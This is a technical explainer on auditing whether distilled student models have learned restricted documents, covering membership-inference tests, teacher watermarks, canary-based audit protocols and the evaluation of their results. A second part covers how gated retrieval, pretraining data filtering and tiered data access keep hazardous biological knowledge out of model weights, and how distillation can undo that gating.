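Checking whether the trained student gives the reference answer an unusually high probability did little better than guessing on one mathematics model. The test's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record not used in training, was 0.516, where guessing gives 0.5. The test fails because the student never trained on the words of the reference answer, only on the teacher's feedback on the student's own answers.

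The researchers' method, Leaky, looks at what the student now writes:

1. Train eight reference models in the same way as the model under test, but without any of the records in question.
2. Give the model under test a question and its reference answer, and have it write eight fresh answers.
3. Compute the log-probability of every token in those answers under that model and each reference model. At this step, the models receive only the question and the preceding tokens.
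4. At each token, subtract the highest of the eight reference values from the tested model's value, which gives a gap d.
5. Average the gaps over each answer, but keep only 4% of the negative ones. Then average the eight results.

For an answer with L tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \Big( \max(d_t, 0) - 0.04 \max(-d_t, 0) \Big)$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The tested model gives the first a probability of 0.60, while the highest reference model gives it 0.30, so the gap is log 2, or 0.69. For the second, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.90, so the gap is −0.12, which shrinks to −0.005. The score is about 0.34.

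Comparing with the highest-scoring reference model is a strict test. Training on other maths problems also makes typical mathematical phrases more probable, but it should do the same in the reference models. In one maths experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, and 83% of those with the largest gaps came from answers to training records. Averaging over all tokens obscures this signal.

The small weight on negative gaps corrects for luck. Models disagree widely on some questions, so the tested model may beat all eight references at one token and fall far behind them at another, even if it never trained on the record. Subtracting a little of the shortfall roughly cancels the lucky leads, and it raised the average AUROC from 0.843 to 0.875.

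### What the Leaky results mean for an auditor

The researchers tested fifteen models, made by training five small students separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming. For each model, they tried to distinguish 512 training records from 512 others. Leaky averaged an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the strongest existing method on each model. When the existing methods scored the same fresh answers, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement comes from scoring fresh answers rather than from the new formula.

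With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the records not used in training, Leaky found between 21% and 74% of the training records, depending on the model, and 46.5% on average. That is impressive when the two kinds of record are equally common, but false alarms can outnumber correct detections when training records are rare. If an auditor tests 10,000 old conversations and the developer used only 100 of them, the test would flag about 46 of those 100 and 99 of the others, so about two out of three flagged conversations would be false alarms.

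The training conditions also made detection easier. The settings imply that the students trained on each record about four to eight times, and the maths students had only 512 records. A single logged answer among millions would presumably be harder to detect.

The test can still be run when the model's probabilities are hidden. In a text-only version, the tester supplies the start of an answer and checks whether the model's next token matches the one it wrote before. The tester then looks for tokens that the tested model predicts and none of the reference models do. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.85, averaging 0.75, and the test found 24% of the training records at a 1% false positive rate. This version took thousands of queries per record and requires an interface that accepts partial answers.

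Tarnfell's case is closer to another experiment, in which the teacher was a frozen copy of the original student. After 100 training steps, the AUROC was 0.699, compared with 0.877 for a larger teacher. Both had risen steadily since step 25. A reference model trained on none of the records scored between 0.490 and 0.533 on the same test, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

None of this shows that Leaky can detect a retrieved document. The privileged context was reference answers, and a question determines its answer much more closely than it determines a long pay table. In the standard version, the tester also already had both the question and the answer. If an HR auditor runs Leaky on "What does a grade 6 technician earn?" and the correct band, a high score suggests that the developer trained on that record, but it doesn't show that an apprentice could extract the band from the model.

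However, the reference answer may matter less than the question. When one maths model wrote fresh answers from the question alone, the test still reached an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.916 when the model also had the reference answer. If that holds for documents, an auditor who has the logged questions but no permission to read the HR folder could still run the test.

### Adapters and differential privacy as defences

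Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce the leak by training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, both with and without differential privacy (ε of about 8). The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with accuracy given as the improvement over the untrained model on a standard test in each subject.

| Subject | Training | Gain in accuracy (points) | AUROC | Training records found at 1% FPR |
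|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All weights | 5.00 | 0.92 | 41.8% |
| Mathematics | LoRA | 2.50 | 0.65 | 9.8% |
| Mathematics | LoRA with differential privacy | 1.67 | 0.49 | 1.4% |
| Medicine | All weights | 3.98 | 0.97 | 74.0% |
| Medicine | LoRA | 2.46 | 0.79 | 26.8% |
| Medicine | LoRA with differential privacy | 0.04 | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| Programming | All weights | 0.57 | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| Programming | LoRA | 0.14 | 0.66 | 14.6% |
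| Programming | LoRA with differential privacy | 0.07 | 0.51 | 2.7% |

With differential privacy, the leakage test did no better than guessing, but in medicine the model also lost nearly all of the benefit of training. The loss is harder to judge in maths and programming. The maths test had 30 problems with eight attempts each, so the 3.33-point difference between full training and differential privacy is eight attempts out of 240. In programming, even full training barely helped, so there was little benefit to lose.

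The adapter may have a lower AUROC only because it learned less. It kept about half of the gain in maths and a quarter of the gain in programming. Weaker learning is a drawback for a developer who wants the student to learn a document's facts, even if it improves privacy.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured result. An ε of 8 allows the true positive rate to be almost 3,000 times the false positive rate, so at a false positive rate of 1% the guarantee doesn't rule out a test that finds every training record. The near-chance scores apply to Leaky and these models, and a better test might score higher. The guarantee is even weaker for a pay table that many conversations quote.

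### When the auditor has only one model

An auditor often can't train eight reference models, especially when auditing someone else's assistant. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls this the one-round setting and describes it as the most realistic. The auditor can query one model but can't train any others, which rules out the strongest known tests.

The weaker tests may miss a leak. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, methods without specially trained reference models scored between 0.47 and 0.61 on the fresh answers. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found much the same for ordinary pretraining text, where a standard test based on the model's loss detected no meaningful signal when the text was repeated only a few times.

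Combining many weak signals can help an auditor who is asking about the whole corpus rather than one document. Suppose training on a record raises its score by a fifth of the standard deviation between records, which is too little to classify any single record. Averaged over 400 independent records, the same shift is four times the standard error and would be hard to attribute to chance.

*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to tell whether one model was distilled from another, used this kind of pooling. Signals from single records weren't enough to detect distillation, but pooling them over an audit set separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones without error. However, the study tested whether a model had learned from a certain teacher. A leak audit would also need to compare the pooled HR records with a matched set from outside the corpus, because HR questions might get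 unusual scores for reasons other than a leak, such as their formal wording.

### Marks in the teacher's outputs

A company that controls the teacher can prepare for an audit by marking what the teacher writes. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, with a new division after every pair of tokens. The teacher then chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader won't notice, but a student that trains on enough of this text picks up some of this preference.

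To test a suspected student, the company gives it n different pieces of text and measures how often its next token is green. If half of all tokens are green and the student never trained on marked text, the share should be close to 0.5. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a cautious upper limit on the probability of seeing a share of g or more by chance:

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

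With 1,000 texts and a share of 0.55, p is 0.007. With a share of 0.52, p is 0.45, which is too high to count as evidence. If the share is still 0.52 over 10,000 texts, p falls to 0.0003. An auditor who can query the student freely can therefore detect a faint mark.

Xu and colleagues' own method makes the mark easier for a student to learn. The older method raises every green token's score by the same amount, including words that would be absurd in context. The new one uses a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives token t a probability of q_t and gives all green tokens together a probability of G, the adjustment is proportional to

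$$q_t(1 - G) \text{ for a green token}, \qquad -q_t G \text{ for a red one}$$

With G at 0.5, a green token with probability 0.4 gets an adjustment of 0.2, while one with probability 0.001 gets 0.0005. The method therefore makes larger adjustments to words that a student might plausibly use. On school mathematics, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, the p-value fell from 0.09 to 0.01.

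Marks do most harm where an answer depends on an exact detail. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, the older method used a strength of 7, which multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 1,100, and the teacher's accuracy on the maths problems was 47%. Suppose the teacher should start the return code with "7" and gives it a probability of 0.99, but "7" is red. If the green tokens have a combined probability of 0.005, the marked teacher writes "7" 15% of the time. For a company's documents, the developer would have to leave codes, names and amounts unmarked and mark the words around them.

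A mark shows that a student trained on some of the teacher's marked text, but not which document or record that text drew on. Tarnfell could narrow this down by using a separate key whenever a restricted document is in the teacher's prompt. A positive result for that key would point to the restricted answers as a group. Xu and colleagues didn't test this extension of the method. The signal may also be weak, because it weakened as the share of marked text in the training data fell, and restricted answers may be a small share of a company's logs.

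The student can also learn the facts without learning the mark. If a developer has another model turn the logged answers into fresh questions and answers, the new text keeps the pay band but not the teacher's word choices. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, so it can learn the mark only if the developer also applies the mark to the probabilities the student learns from.

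### When only the questions are known

An auditor may know which questions a developer collected but not the answers that the student trained on. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this case. The model answers a question by always choosing its most likely token, and the test measures how far the probabilities of the first 300 tokens fall short of 1. These probabilities tend to be closer to 1 when the question was in the student's training set. The test needs no reference models, so an auditor can run it on a single model if that model's token probabilities are available.

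Its reliability varied widely between datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.918 for a 32-billion-parameter student trained on a dataset called S1. On two other datasets, it scored between 0.562 and 0.728 across three model sizes. Methods that used only the probability of the question's own words were near chance throughout.

The students in that study trained on long worked solutions, so the test could use hundreds of tokens, whereas an answer about a pay band might have twenty. High confidence also doesn't prove that a model trained on a question, since it will be close to certain about a common question that it has never trained on. Most importantly for a leak audit, the test identifies questions and not sources. It might show that the developer trained the model on "What does a grade 6 technician earn?", but not whether the answer came from the pay table or was "Please ask HR".

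### An audit protocol

These tests fail in different ways, so a careful audit combines several of them. For Tarnfell's assistant, the steps could be:

1. Before the assistant starts answering questions, plant random canaries in the restricted documents, in places that people will ask about. Keep a second set of random codes that never goes into any document.
2. Before looking at any results, write down the questions, the number of attempts, the cutoffs and the tests. Four tests with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can give a false alarm up to 4% of the time.
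3. Train a copy of the model with a deliberate leak, using the normal training data plus some restricted answers. Vary how often each answer appears.
4. Remove the search tool. Ask the original model, the new assistant and the deliberately leaky copy about restricted and matched facts. Use several wordings, questions in both directions, and open requests such as "List the pay grades".
5. If the model reports its probabilities, rank every canary and every unused code.
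6. If the training records and enough computing power are available, train reference models and run membership inference on the records as a group.
7. Report every test, including those that found nothing, with the number of items and the margin of error.

The auditor should also keep the test conversations out of the company's logs. These conversations contain the restricted questions and possibly the correct answers, so using the logs in the next round of training could cause a leak.

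Testing the copy with the deliberate leak shows how much weight to give a negative result on the real assistant. If the tests can't find the answers that the developer put into that copy eight times, a negative result means very little. If they find nearly all the answers that appeared eight times but none that appeared once, the audit can rule out a strong leak but not a weak one.

The number of canaries also limits how much leakage the test can rule out. If none of 20 canaries ranks in the top 1%, the true share that would rank there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 canaries and no hits, that upper bound falls to 1%. These bounds apply only to facts that resemble the canaries in how often people asked about them and how the answers used them, so a canary that came up in four conversations is a poor guide to a pay band that came up in forty.

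A negative result also applies only to one version of the model and one set of questions. Someone may find a wording that the auditor didn't try, and the next fine-tuning run may add what this one left out. Tarnfell's auditor should therefore report the test results rather than claim that the HR folder hasn't leaked. For example, the auditor could report that the tests recovered 18 of 20 codes from the copy with the deliberate leak and none from the new assistant, and state how often each code had appeared in training.

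## Restricting hazardous knowledge through retrieval, and what distillation does to the restriction

Some scientific knowledge could help people build weapons. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that researchers also need it to develop vaccines and other defences. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests using retrieval to limit access to this knowledge. A provider would remove the material from the model's training data, keep it in a separate collection, and let the model search that collection only for trusted users.

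Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a question that only a restricted paper answers. The search system checks that the provider has approved the researcher, then returns the paper, and the model uses it to answer. When someone without approval asks the same question, the search returns nothing, and the model's weights don't contain the answer either.

This gives the provider several kinds of control:

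- It can check each user's identity before a search.
- It can approve a researcher for some papers and not others.
- It can log who retrieved which paper, and when.
- It can revoke a user's access, or withdraw a paper, before the next search.
- It can correct an answer by replacing the paper behind it.

All of this assumes that filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, and that the model can still use a paper on a subject it has barely encountered.

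### Keeping the material out of the weights

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on these subjects. Their stronger filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the restricted subjects. Their scores in other subjects didn't fall.

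The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They think getting good data would be harder, since the benchmark and papers they used cost over $200,000 to assemble. A gated collection is that kind of data, so the provider has to protect it from theft as well as unapproved searches.

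Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

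The experiment also shows that a filter is hard to judge in advance. The classifier that did best on invented test documents made the results worse when added as a second check on real training data.

Filtering seems to work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to reach the same level in medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to give medical text a lower probability. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers.

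Medicine may be an easy case for filtering because it is a large and fairly distinct field. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and it is expensive and error-prone on the largest datasets.

### Using a paper the model has never seen

To test whether filtered models could use restricted material, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract in the prompt. This is a weakness in a model with public weights, because anyone can supply the text. But it also lets a provider that controls the model and the document collection keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights and supply it through retrieval.

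The test was easy, though, because the researchers asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can find an answer in an abstract, but not that it could help a virologist compare twenty papers. A model with little virology in its weights might lack the background knowledge needed to understand those papers.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of chosen subjects breaks down, could stop models from using the abstracts. A model trained this way would also be unable to help approved researchers with those subjects, so a provider would need one model for them and another for everyone else. None of the defences in the study withstood a combined attack.

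The gate therefore protects only what people can't get elsewhere. Someone who already has the paper can put it in the prompt.

### Removable text in SILO

In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Min, Gururangan and colleagues had proposed a similar split for legal reasons. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on text that was out of copyright or under permissive licences. Copyrighted and private text went into a datastore that the model used only when making predictions, so an owner could withdraw a book by having it deleted from the datastore.

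Their better method consults the datastore at every token. It finds stored passages that resemble the text so far and builds a distribution, P_kNN, from the tokens that came next in those passages. It then mixes this with the model's own distribution:

$$P(y \mid x) = \lambda P_{LM}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) P_{kNN}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and λ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. A deleted passage can no longer contribute to P_kNN.

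Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. Perplexity averaged 19.0 without the datastore and 12.0 with it across eight kinds of text, most of which the permissive data covered poorly. A similar model trained mostly on restricted text averaged 11.3, so the datastore closed about 91% of the gap. Placing retrieved text in the prompt closed only 27% of it.

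One experiment tested the effect of withdrawing text from the datastore, using the Harry Potter books. When the model predicted one book with the other six in the datastore, perplexity averaged 12.9. Deleting those six raised it to 16.5, close to the model's 17.4 without a datastore.

SILO doesn't check who is asking, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent copying from the datastore. Deleting a document from the datastore also wouldn't change a student model already distilled from SILO's predictions.

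Deleting one database entry may not be enough to restrict knowledge, even without a student model. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) studied a model that looks up facts in a database. Its developers masked the returned values during training to discourage memorization (*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, 2025).

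Raeesi and Roed ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted a fact and then asked about it. With the database switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of tests, which is further evidence that masking works. With the database on, it gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of tests on the original database and 13.6% on a version with extra entries that led to the same answers. Its accuracy on that version was about 33% before the deletions, so it kept roughly two fifths of that accuracy. A provider that withdraws a paper would likewise have to look for other papers that give the same information.

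### Tiered access to biological data

Biosecurity researchers want similar restrictions on access to the data that specialized biological models train on. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts this data into five levels by how much it could help a model predict or design dangerous viruses. A related group argued for such controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the proposed access rule for each level and some of the security measures that level adds.

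| Level | Access | Added security |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access | Logs, limits on download rates, alerts for unusual use |
| 2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| 3 | Approval of each use | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | Screening in advance | Records of data origin, facial recognition |

Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, though not for large AI training runs. If someone trained a model on high-hazard data there, the system would block them from taking the weights out. This rule treats the weights as a possible copy of the data, and a distilled student should be treated the same way.

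Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples for each level preliminary, because it's still uncertain which data give a model which abilities. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The model did poorly on tasks about human viruses, and later training on such genomes improved some of its abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. So it's unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

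### What distillation removes

The provider might train its next public model on answers from approved sessions, either accidentally, by reusing logs, or deliberately, to make a cheaper copy of the model that researchers like. The restricted paper would then be the privileged context, and the public model would be the student.

| Control | With gated retrieval | After a student has learned the answer |
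|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Apply to every search | Apply only to the model as a whole |
| Limits by paper | The search leaves out papers the user can't open | The weights have no such limits |
| Logs | Show which paper the model used | Show only the question and answer |
| Revoking a user's access | Stops the next search | Works only if the user also loses the model |
| Withdrawing a paper | Keeps it out of later prompts | Leaves the learned facts in place |
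| Correction | Takes effect at the next search | Needs more training |

If the provider has approved 200 researchers and its public model has a million users, the number of people who can ask for the answer grows about 5,000-fold. If the provider publishes the weights, it also loses the identity checks and logs, because anyone can run a copy.

The student would learn only parts of what the researchers asked about, but those are likely to be the most useful parts of the collection.

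It is unclear how much danger this adds. The distillation experiments used harmless material such as codes, news and manuals, and none of them distilled a gated collection into a filtered model. Kujanpää and colleagues' student models were noticeably worse at combining facts from two paragraphs than at recalling single facts, so a student might pick up isolated details without being able to apply them. But O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used scientific papers as training text, so their results don't show that a filtered model can safely train on grounded answers.

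Some designs keep the knowledge in the weights and control access there. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate module for each dual-use field, which the provider can switch off for unapproved users. With the modules off, models of up to 5 billion parameters behaved much like models trained on filtered data. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves the knowledge in the ordinary weights and trains the model to refuse unless the provider's system inserts a special marker. Neither design can withdraw a single paper. Both also have the same problem with distillation, because a student trained on the unlocked model's answers may have neither the module nor the marker.

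### Is the gate worth having?

The main argument for a gate is that the alternatives are worse for legitimate research. Filtering without a gate withholds the material even from legitimate researchers, and open publication makes it permanently available to anyone. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who helped write the data-level proposal, argues that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be tracked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, also recommends tiered access to biological AI tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which was based on interviews with more than 20 experts and tries to balance security with fair access.

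Critics reply that much of the information is already public. This objection is strong for published papers, since a person can search the web without the provider's help. It's weaker for new data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules only to data that scientists haven't produced yet.

A model might also work out restricted facts from permitted ones. For example, a model that knows the weight of a pump and of all but one of its parts can calculate the weight of the remaining part. *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment methods could serve censors, therefore goes too far in claiming that a model can't produce information missing from its original training unless someone adds it later, through training or the prompt. As models get better at reasoning, a provider may have to restrict more material to protect the same facts. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers how much to restrict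 an open question, and asks whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough.

Broad restrictions have greater drawbacks, and they give whoever sets them power over what others can learn. *Position* warns that the same filters could remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Scientists who request human genetic data under existing rules can wait months for decisions, which some find arbitrary, so Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. But researchers may need the data before anyone has declared an outbreak, and *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this issue about the first days of the pandemic.

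Finally, an approved user can copy an answer. Logs may record who saw it and rate limits can slow bulk copying, but the provider can't take the answer back. The copy may also end up in a training set, as a pay band might if a manager pasted it into a new chat.

### Protecting the restriction

The most direct protection is to keep approved sessions, and anything derived from them, out of every training set. This should exclude less training data than it would for Tarnfell's HR folder, because approved sessions are probably a tiny share of a public service's traffic.

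The provider may still want to use these sessions to improve its service for researchers. It could train a separate model on them and keep that model behind the same gate. Every user of that model would then need approval for all the papers used in those sessions.

Like Tarnfell, the provider has to know which answers drew on restricted documents. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant records of where data came from, but warn that these records have to work across all the tools people use and that organizations often resist the extra administration. Watermarks may not survive editing. Decoy records can reveal misuse when someone opens them, and could also serve as canaries if the logs contain questions about them. Legitimate researchers have to be able to recognize the decoys, or they might use false data.

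Limiting the detail in answers reduces what a student can learn from them. A secure research environment might release only statistics or a checked summary, for instance. This also makes the answers less useful, and it has two gaps when someone trains on them:

- Limits for each user don't limit the log. If 200 researchers can each get 20 answers a day, the provider's log can collect 4,000 a day.
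- A check on the text doesn't cover the teacher's probabilities. If a rule replaces exact figures with ranges, the teacher's distribution may still favour the exact figure, and a student that trains on soft targets can learn it. The developer would have to train only on the checked text, or apply the same limits to the distributions.

The provider should also repeat the leak tests before each release. The original filtered model should know little about the restricted subjects, which gives the provider a better baseline than most companies have. Harmless planted codes are the safest test items, since a file of real questions and answers would itself be hazardous.

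Direct questions can miss knowledge that a model has learned but doesn't readily reveal. To address a similar problem, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed field before measuring what it knew. In a secure setting, a provider could give the new model and the original filtered model the same small amount of training on a harmless stand-in for the restricted material. If the new model improved much faster, it would probably have learned related knowledge from the gated answers. The provider would then need to return to a version it had kept from before the model was trained on those answers.
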